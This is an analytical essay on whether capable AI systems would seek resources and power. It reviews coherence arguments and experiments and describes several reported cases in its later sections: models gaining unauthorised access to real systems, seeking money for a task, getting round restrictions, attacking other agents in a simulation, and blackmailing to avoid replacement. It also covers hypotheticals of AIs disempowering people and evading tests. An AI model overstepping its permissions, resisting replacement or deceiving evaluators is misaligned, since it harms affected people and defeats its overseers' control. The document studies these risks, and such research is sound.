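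In an online discussion of the framework, one participant argued for trade over seizure, since an AI could sell its services and buy its paperclips without starting a war against people and other AIs. The participant added that people also differ in their values, yet rarely try to overthrow everyone else. Another reply pointed out that the same considerations applied to early humans and Neanderthals, and the Neanderthals still died out. Neither comparison is very informative. Most people have no realistic chance of overthrowing everyone else, so their restraint is weak evidence of how an AI with that chance would act, and Neanderthals could have died out without anyone deciding to eliminate them.

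### Whether a small concern for people is enough

An AI can have slightly wrong values without being dangerous, as in Thorstad's example of one that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values could be wrong enough to threaten humanity. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI regards human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that the progress it could make on that goal outweighs the harm to people.

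How much an AI must care about people to leave them free depends partly on how it values additional amounts of whatever else it wants. The iron in the Earth would make about 2 × 10^27 paperclips weighing one gram each. Suppose a paperclip maximiser also valued the freedom of each of 8 billion people as highly as 10^15 paperclips. Their freedom would be worth 8 × 10^24 paperclips to it, less than half of one per cent of what it could make from the planet, so it would still prefer to use the iron. The 10^55 paperclips it could make elsewhere would not change this, because it values each additional paperclip as much as the last.

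Now suppose that its utility grows with the logarithm of the number of paperclips. Once it had 10^55 paperclips from elsewhere, doubling that number would add 0.69 to its utility, but using the Earth's iron would add only 2 × 10^−28. Almost any concern for people would then make it leave the iron alone. The weight needed for protection can therefore be far higher or far lower than the 1/2 that protected a region in the Bit Universe.

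But people could also be a threat. Suppose that leaving them free creates a 1 per cent chance that they will build a rival AI, which will take half of everything. The AI with logarithmic utility would expect to lose 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007 units of utility. This is more than 10^25 times what the iron is worth to it, so even if the AI cared about people more than enough to protect them from mining, it might not leave them free.

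In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a more optimistic comparison with states, which seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The philosophers are sympathetic to this point, but note that states also deter one another, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that people might treat AIs very badly, for example by constantly replacing them and taking what they produce. An AI treated this way would have more to gain from seizing power.

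They split this danger into three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. If these were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, for example, the overall probability would be about 3 per cent. That would be enough for their argument, which requires only that convergence lower the chance of successfully aligning AI with human values by a few percentage points.

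Thorstad doubts that good training would produce an AI with so little concern for people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would consider doing this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a language model can recognise what is wrong with such a plan, but it is weak evidence of how much weight an AI would give to people's interests if it could gain by ignoring them.

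An AI might also care enough about people to keep them alive but not enough to leave them in charge. Keeping them alive could use very few of its resources, while leaving them in charge would let them switch it off or build a rival. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's framework imagined one way this could happen. AIs gain control lawfully and then decide that people use too many resources. The AIs reduce people's rights and numbers until only a small population is left, in something like a nature reserve.

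## Whether a capable AI would behave as an optimiser of a fixed goal

Most agents in the calculations so far have one utility function and pick the option with the highest expected utility. The argument's first premise is that a capable AI would behave this way. Omohundro expected this because he thought a self-improving system would get rid of preferences that lead to sure losses. Later writers developed this idea into what they call coherence arguments.

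### Money pumps

Suppose an AI that runs a workshop prefers a press to a lathe, a drill to a press, and a lathe to a drill. It will pay $1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It starts with a lathe and $100, and a trader offers it one swap after another:

| Swap | The AI now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lathe | $100 |
| Lathe for press | Press | $99 |
| Press for drill | Drill | $98 |
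| Drill for lathe | Lathe | $97 |

After 33 rounds of this, the AI has the same lathe and $1. No utility function fits its preferences among the three machines, because the drill would need a higher number than the press, the press a higher number than the lathe, and the lathe a higher number than the drill. An AI with utilities of 1 for the lathe, 2 for the press and 3 for the drill would pay $2 to get the drill and then stop trading.

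Coherence arguments extend this to every departure from expected utility. According to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness:* given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
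- *Independence:* if it prefers A to B, it prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when what it gets otherwise is the same.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.

If breaking any of these conditions exposed an AI to sure losses, the AI and its developers would have reason to fix the problem. With enough pressure to be competent, the AI would become an expected utility maximiser.

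### Options that an agent cannot rank

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for this conclusion establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the four conditions with utility maximisation but does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

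Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

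Gaps in an AI's preferences can lead to losses too. Suppose an AI prefers a lathe and $10 to the lathe alone, but has no preference between a drill and either of those. It might swap the lathe and $10 for the drill, then swap the drill for the lathe alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost $10.

But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the lathe and $10, the AI would keep the drill. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this policy without acting against its preferences if it knows what trades are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. It is then safe from this kind of money pump without being an expected utility maximiser.

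A critic responded with a short theorem. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation *x* to situation *y*, with a negative amount if it would have to receive money. Suppose no round trip ever costs the agent money overall. If it would pay to move from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, then

$$P(z,x) < 0,$$

because otherwise the trip from *x* to *y* to *z* and back would cost it money. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles like the one in the workshop. As the critic acknowledged, it also assumes completeness, since *P* puts a price on every move. By the end they agreed on most of the substance. The critic's view was that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, but that there are other plausible reasons to expect AIs with goals. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim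 more precisely and sets out to prove it false in general.

An AI with preferential gaps could still gather resources. Suppose it values both paperclips and people's freedom but has no exchange rate between them. Building solar panels in an empty desert would let it make more paperclips without reducing anyone's freedom, so it would prefer to build them. Building panels over a town would let it make more paperclips but leave people less free, so it may have no preference between building and not building. Its values would then neither require nor rule out building there.

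### How much inconsistency competition would remove

Bales (*Will AI avoid exploitation?*, 2025) thinks philosophers have produced money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence but not for continuity. The closest case to a money pump for continuity is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some disaster. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though the trade may look foolish.

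Bales also doubts that highly capable systems would get rid of every exploitable preference. Company boards face tough competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a board has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the cycles do little harm in practice or because voting has other benefits.

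An AI with cyclic preferences loses money only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Consistent preferences would not protect it from fraud or threats, so its developers might do better to improve its judgement about money. Consistency also takes a lot of computation, because finding the act with the highest expected utility becomes intractable when an agent distinguishes very many possible states of the world.

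Bales also points out that if the workshop AI improves itself by designing a successor without the cycle, it has to reverse or drop one of its own preferences. A successor that prefers the drill to the lathe, for example, will pay $1 to swap a lathe for a drill, which the original AI regards as paying to be worse off. The original therefore has a reason not to build this successor, though building it may still be better than losing $99 to a trader.

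Bales concludes that pressure towards competence would make AIs more like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often face or in which others are likely to exploit them. This conclusion is much weaker than the first premise, but more plausible.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Knowing that an AI maximises expected utility would not, by itself, help anyone predict what it would do. Gallow's point that any act is best under some utility function also applies to the workshop AI's 99 swaps. Its utilities might depend on time, for example, so that it most wants a press on Monday, a drill on Tuesday and a lathe on Wednesday. Bales uses a similar example to argue that any behaviour fits some utility function. An AI could therefore maximise expected utility whether it never gathered resources or took everything.

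Defenders of the convergence argument can answer that the useful predictions come from simple goals about the outside world. Suppose an observer watches an AI make 20 choices, each between two acts. A utility function made up afterwards can fit any of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sequences, so it doesn't help predict the next choice. But if the observer had correctly predicted all 20 choices from the hypothesis that the AI maximises paperclips, luck would be a poor explanation, and the hypothesis would be a good guide to the next choice.

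Turner has defended a version of this answer. Turner agreed that utility functions drawn uniformly from all those defined over complete histories of the universe might not produce instrumental convergence. But simple reward functions often let an agent earn more reward by repeating the same process, which gives it a reason to keep itself running. Turner conjectured that weighting simpler utility functions more heavily might put most of the total weight on functions that favour power.

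Restricting the first premise to simple goals about the world makes it informative, but money-pump arguments don't support the restricted version. An AI can avoid every sure loss and still have a complicated goal, or one that mostly concerns its own conduct. Whether it has a simple goal about the world depends on how people train it.

### What training could produce instead

Suppose a coding AI has to finish a program tonight. If it works normally, it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing. If it also takes over a server that it has no permission to use, the chance rises to 97 per cent. An AI that cares only about finishing takes over the server, but training might produce an AI that works differently:

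- An AI with *learned habits* writes code, tests it and fixes it, because training reinforced those steps. It may never ask which of all possible acts would make success most likely. It might even understand the case for taking the server and not act on it.
- An AI with *several values* weighs finishing against honesty or respect for property. If it counts the theft as a loss of 0.2, taking the server is worth 0.97 − 0.2 = 0.77 to it, so it works normally.
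- An AI with *a rule about its own actions* excludes unauthorised access before it compares the remaining options.

These AIs might behave alike on an easy task and differently on a hard one. Suppose working normally has only a 10 per cent chance of success. The AI with several values now takes the server, because 0.77 is greater than 0.1. The AI with the rule still refuses. The AI with learned habits might look for less familiar methods, and what it does then depends on what training taught it to do when its usual methods fail.

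### Amodei's objection

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei made a similar objection, arguing that people who think AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He wrote that the argument rests on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by choosing whatever has the best consequences. Anthropic's research, he wrote, had found models to be much more psychologically complex, and he cited its work on introspection and on the personas that models adopt. Amodei still considers power-seeking a real risk, but thinks it could arise in less straightforward ways.

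One critic replied that present models seldom behave like power-seeking optimisers because they are not yet very powerful. In the critic's view, pursuing goals strategically is so useful in markets, games and biology that an AI that didn't do it could not do the most ambitious things people want from AI. The critic added that even if one company built a very capable AI that did not seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

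A defender of Amodei answered that a programming agent could know that taking over the world would slightly improve its chance of finishing a program, and still just write the program. Experts often do their best work by recognising what a situation calls for, without comparing every possible plan. The defender granted that some things people do, such as landing on the Moon, need a lot of strategic planning, and would not want to risk building a superhuman AI based on this argument alone.

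Amodei's objection succeeds against the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, because habits and personas are real alternatives to single-minded optimisation. But it doesn't show that those alternatives would survive heavy training on long, difficult projects. The critic's point about competition is also plausible, but it supports a different claim, that power-seeking AIs may end up with most of the resources if they outcompete the rest, even if most capable AIs don't seek power.

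### Measuring how models fail

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about a paperclip maximiser assume that a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent", meaning that it would consistently pursue one goal. People are the most intelligent animals and are often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. In a small survey, four people listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

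Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related idea on AI models by giving each model the same question at least 30 times. They divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is defined as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if nearly all its error comes from inconsistency.

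On coding tasks, the team recorded which unit tests the model's program passed in each of 30 runs. For a single test that the model passes with probability *p*, the average error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

For a single test, the measure is the pass rate. A model that improves from passing once in ten tries to passing nine times in ten goes from 0.1 to 0.9, and so counts as more "incoherent".

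The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed real software problems. On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. In coding, the models generally failed a larger share of the tests on the longer tasks, so the rise was not simply an effect of higher pass rates.

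Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared each model's answers to the same question, splitting them into those with more and less reasoning than the median. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the answers with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, as statistical theory predicts, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

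Model size had less uniform effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

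The team concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. They made an exception for bad goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and thought their results made that problem relatively more important.

Critics disputed both the measure and the conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is "incoherent", but it hardly ever fails, so it could be extremely good at pursuing a goal that harms people. The critique also notes that in Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* questions the comparison of longer and shorter attempts. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning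 may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The difference between longer and shorter attempts would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. If a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same over time or across copies of the model. The errors of a deceptive AI that consistently worked towards the wrong outcome would show up as bias. But Hägele and colleagues agreed that their original wording had caused confusion, and revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

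The results are good evidence that these models often failed erratically on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether a capable AI would have a stable goal. An AI that deliberately behaved well in tests would make no errors for the measure to classify. An AI seeking more computing power might also ask for it on one run and take it on another. A measure based on its answers could classify this as variance even though its goal never changed.

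An AI also does not need to be very coherent to be dangerous. One participant in the discussion of the critique suggested that a roundworm may be more coherent than a person, but that a person is far more dangerous to other creatures.

### Whether the goal would stay fixed

Bostrom and Omohundro expect a capable agent to protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require this. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and in their view an agent never violates means-rationality by giving up a goal.

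In a critic's adaptation of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argues that choosing not to press it is irrational, because on the first day she still wants a blue wall and needs to press the button to get one. If she doesn't press it, stopping on the second day is not irrational, because she no longer has a reason to paint.

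Whether the critic is right about an AI depends on how the AI evaluates the future. Suppose an AI that values only paperclips makes 10 a day for ten days. After the first day, it can switch to valuing only cakes, and would then bake 10 a day instead. If it judges the whole period by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 100 and switching scores 10, so it refuses to switch. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, both options score 100. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that judges each day this way would have a reason to give itself goals that were very easy to satisfy.

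Southan replied that the paper claims only that means-rationality does not require an AI to keep its goal. It does not predict that AIs will change their goals, or assume that they want to satisfy as many goals as possible. An AI might well keep its goal, because doing so usually makes success more likely. The commenter agreed that an AI need not judge the future by its present goal, but expected developers to build AIs that do, because people roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it depends on what AIs will be like, whereas the convergence thesis should apply to any superintelligence.

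The resource argument does not need a goal that lasts for ever. In the ten-step model, doubling the stock was worthwhile if 2γ was greater than 1, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent also has a probability *h* of losing its goal at each step, and its present self gives no value to what it does after that. Doubling is then worthwhile if

$$2\gamma(1-h) > 1.$$

With γ = 0.9, the agent should keep doubling its stock as long as *h* is below about 44 per cent. If the stock grew by only 5 per cent a step, the agent would invest only if *h* was below about 4.8 per cent, even if it did not discount the future. An AI with unstable goals could therefore have good reason to take resources that bring quick benefits, but little reason to begin a project that would take centuries.

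## What experiments on AI systems show

Experiments can partly answer whether capable AIs gather resources for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave, and researchers now have systems capable enough to study. Most studies so far were not designed to test the convergence claim, so their results need to be interpreted with some care.

### What a fair test would need

A test of the convergence thesis should vary the goal and keep the situation the same. Suppose a model has ten hours of computing time for a job and can get ten more by taking another team's share. The job could be to design a paperclip factory, translate a novel, or search for large prime numbers. If the thesis is right, the model will tend to take the extra time for all three jobs. If this tendency comes from skill at finding good plans, more capable models should show it more strongly.

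The test should also include a job for which extra time is useless, such as adding two numbers. An agent that reasons about means would leave the other team's time alone. An agent that takes resources out of habit, or because AIs in stories do, might take it anyway. Further comparisons would help to separate other explanations:

| Possible reason for taking the time | Comparison that would test it |
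|---|---|
| It helps with the job | Make the extra time useless |
| The instructions seem to allow it | State clearly that the model must not take it |
| The model is imitating stories about AI | Train a similar model without those stories |
| The model thinks nothing is at stake | Give it stronger evidence that the consequences are real |

Even this design may not compare different final goals, because a model may have the same final goal in all three jobs, such as doing what its users ask. A complete test would train otherwise similar models to have different final goals, but it is hard to tell which goal a model has learned, as the CoinRun example showed.

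A model that takes resources only to finish its assigned job still fits Bostrom's thesis, which is about seeking resources as a means to other goals. Taking them only for the job counts against a different idea, that the model had developed an ambition of its own.

### Changing the instructions

InstrumentalEval is a benchmark of 76 written scenarios designed to bring out behaviour associated with instrumental convergence. Its categories include avoiding shutdown, self-replication, hacking and deception. Hoscilowicz (2026) used it in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* to test how much a short addition to the prompt changes a model's answers.

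Hoscilowicz tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, using two different additions to the prompt. One instructed the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other instructed it to be transparent and to comply with people who overrode it. Hoscilowicz then used another model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each answer proposed or endorsed a convergent strategy.

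For the 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, the rate was 81.69 per cent with the first addition and 2.82 per cent with the second. These percentages match 58 and 2 answers out of 71. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it mainly shows that the model followed instructions. The first addition recommended some of the behaviour the judge was checking for, so a high rate is weak evidence that the model inferred on its own that resources would be useful. Rates for the scenarios without either addition would have been better evidence of the models' ordinary tendencies, but Hoscilowicz does not report them.

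The experiment is also poorly suited to testing convergence, because it pairs each scenario with two different instructions about means rather than with several different final goals. It does show that this kind of tendency need not be fixed. An AI that cares enough about following instructions can have many uses for resources without pursuing them, which is consistent with Thorstad's distinction between useful and pursued goals.

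Model size made no consistent difference. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the larger one gave more convergent answers than the smaller one with the first addition (58% against 51%) and slightly fewer with the second (2% against 3%). Among the models trained for longer reasoning, the larger one gave fewer with both (52% against 58%, and 3% against 7%). Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. Written answers are also weak evidence of how a model would act, since it can endorse a plan without having to carry it out.

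### A simulated world with too little food

In the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), each model controls an agent on a 30-by-30 grid. The agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it gains 50 when it steps on a food source. It dies when it runs out of energy. It can share energy with other agents, or kill them and take theirs.

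An agent run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy while working alone for 200 steps. Moving at every step would have used only 400, so it gathered far more than it needed to stay alive. But its prompt didn't specify how long the simulation would last or give it any other goal.

The agents also collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt described their surroundings as a list of coordinates rather than as a map made of text characters. A model that gathers few resources may therefore just be bad at finding them. In a later experiment with many agents and plenty of food, agents run by GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had enough, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring.

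Masumori and Ikegami ran trials in which two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of these trials. One of its agents sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

In another experiment, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north, but put a lethal strip of poison in the way. The percentages and standard deviations they report match six trials for each model in each condition, which gives these counts:

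| Model | Attacked (standard prompt) | Attacked (told it was a game) | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Six trials are too few for firm conclusions. Even if the game sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, the six attacks would split at least this unevenly between the two conditions about 8 per cent of the time by chance. A model that attacked in 30 per cent of trials would have a 12 per cent chance of never attacking in six trials.

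Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the attacks reflected "genuine survival instincts rather than strategic game-playing". The model could also have been continuing a survival story in the first condition and a friendlier game in the second. The standard prompt is itself dramatic. It warns the agent that it can die, lists killing among its options, and asks for its "thoughts and feelings" at every step. Replacing "kill" with "eliminate" made little difference in preliminary trials, so that word probably didn't cause the attacks, but the rest of the setting might have.

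The attacks are also poor evidence of *instrumental* reasoning, because the standard prompt gave the agents no goal that staying alive would serve. With no food on the grid, an attacker that stood still could live for at most about 20 extra steps.

The poison experiment did give the models a goal, which was to reach the treasure. When the route crossed poison, four of the eight models each went for the treasure in only two of six trials, though GPT-4o-mini did so in only three of six even when the route was safe. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as the models putting self-preservation ahead of the task. But an agent that values its life only as a means to the treasure should accept death if it can get the treasure first. The prompt said only that an agent that stepped on poison would "die soon", so the models may have differed on whether they would live long enough to reach the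 treasure. If they expected to die on the way, refusing made sense even if they cared only about the treasure. If they expected to reach it, refusing suggests that they valued survival for its own sake or were imitating characters who do.

The study shows no clear trend with capability either. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, and GPT-4o attacked while its smaller version did not. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both went for the treasure every time. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

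### Looking for money to finish a task

A case of resource-seeking outside a simulation came to light by accident in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic published a longer assessment on 9 September, describing four incidents made up of seven test runs.

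In the incident that Anthropic found most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. To open an online account, it needed an email address. Registering one required a phone number, and getting a phone number required money. The model looked for money, including cryptocurrency, but failed to get any. It then found a free email service and carried on with the task.

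This is a clear example of a resource becoming an instrumental goal, since the task was to find data and money was several steps removed from it.

The model sought only enough to pay for a phone number, and it no longer needed even that once it had a free alternative. This is closer to Sharadin's example of buying a stick of gum than to the paperclip maximiser. In none of the incidents did Anthropic find evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The incident therefore supports the first part of the argument, that capable agents will gather some resources, but not the conclusion that they will gather as many as they can.

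This evidence also comes from a single run of one kind of task. All four incidents involved cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner, and such exercises reward persistence in getting past obstacles. Nobody gave Mythos 5 a different goal in the same situation to see whether it would look for money again. A habit learned from many similar exercises could explain its behaviour just as well as new reasoning about how to reach its goal.

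None of the prompts stated which systems the models were allowed to attack or where they could look for the data. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Ambiguity in the prompts therefore seems to explain much of what Opus 4.7 did, but it explains Mythos 5's behaviour less completely.

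### How often models had the opportunity

After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. The rate of seven runs in 481 million shows little about what models do when they have both the chance to take something and a use for it. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and many of those would have involved ordinary tasks with no reason to do anything drastic.

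The rate was much higher where models did have the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This figure comes from one kind of exercise, and it measures how often the model overstepped its task, not how often it sought resources.

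Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes cases in which Claude got round restrictions to reach data it was not supposed to have. The company judged that the real-world effects were minimal and that the behaviour was significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents. Data can be a resource in the broad sense, but obtaining particular data is very different from accumulating energy, money or computing power for general use.

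These reports cover cases that Anthropic looked for because something had gone wrong. They show that such behaviour happens, but they are not a random sample of situations or goals, so nobody can use them to estimate how many goals would lead a model to seek resources.

### Whether the models thought it was a simulation

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If it believed this, its search for money is weaker evidence of what it would do when real people could lose something. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but had changed its mind by September.

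Anthropic tested the explanation by editing the evidence Mythos 5 saw and re-running the model from particular points in the episode. This is close to the fourth comparison in the table of explanations, because the task stayed the same while the evidence of real consequences became stronger. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

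The investigators also showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

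More careful analysis confirmed the behaviour but changed the explanation for it. The new explanation still doesn't require a strong desire for resources. A model that cares too much about finishing its task, or too little about other people, would behave the same way. Thorstad calls these conditions rapid swamping and catastrophic underweighting, though here they occur on a much smaller scale than disempowering humanity.

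A third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped the attack when it realised its mistake. But when Anthropic re-ran the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its restraint may have been luck. An incident usually provides only one run per model, which can be misleading about what the model tends to do.

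Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true here, so the results may not carry over to real situations.

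### Learning from stories

In older experiments set in fictional workplaces, Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Instrumental convergence is one explanation for the blackmail. An AI that expects people to replace it has a reason to prevent this, whatever its goals are, because it couldn't achieve them afterwards.

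Anthropic later reached a different conclusion. It believes that the models first picked up the behaviour from online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also says its newer models no longer behave this way. Masumori and Ikegami explain their results similarly, but point to human writing in general. People often write about staying alive and getting what they need, and a model that learns to predict such writing may pick up the same patterns.

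On either account, a model could act to protect itself without reasoning that survival would help it achieve some further goal. The behaviour could then be common among models with very different goals because developers train them on much the same text. Researchers who varied the assigned goal could find the same behaviour every time and mistake the effect of shared training text for convergence. The version of the test with a useless resource would help separate the two, because a model that was only imitating its training text would probably still seek the resource.

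However, a model may learn a plan from fiction and still choose it because it suits the task. Anthropic's success in removing the blackmail is better evidence that developers can change such behaviour than of where it came from, because training could have removed an imitated pattern, given the model a strong aversion to blackmail, or taught it to recognise that kind of test.

### Capability and restraint

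In the simulated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than the older Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally decreased over successive models, and that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it further. These results do not show resource-seeking becoming more common as models improve, which should happen if it came mainly from skill at planning. Across these models, differences in training seem to have mattered more than any general effect of capability.

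However, capability and training changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The tendency might have grown if Anthropic had improved the models' skills and changed nothing else. Anthropic also added evaluations aimed at these behaviours after the incidents, so good results on similar tests may become less informative about unfamiliar situations.

Current models may also refrain from seeking resources because they could not get much. Suppose an AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 60 per cent. If its chance is 1 per cent, no test of its ordinary behaviour will distinguish it from an AI that would never try.

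METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but METR thought it probably could not carry out advanced research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably by itself. This limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of a disaster.

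Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities or to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It said this could be wrong if models recognised tests more often than the company believed, or if their abilities and inclinations changed suddenly as developers made them larger.

In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They thought the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident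 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

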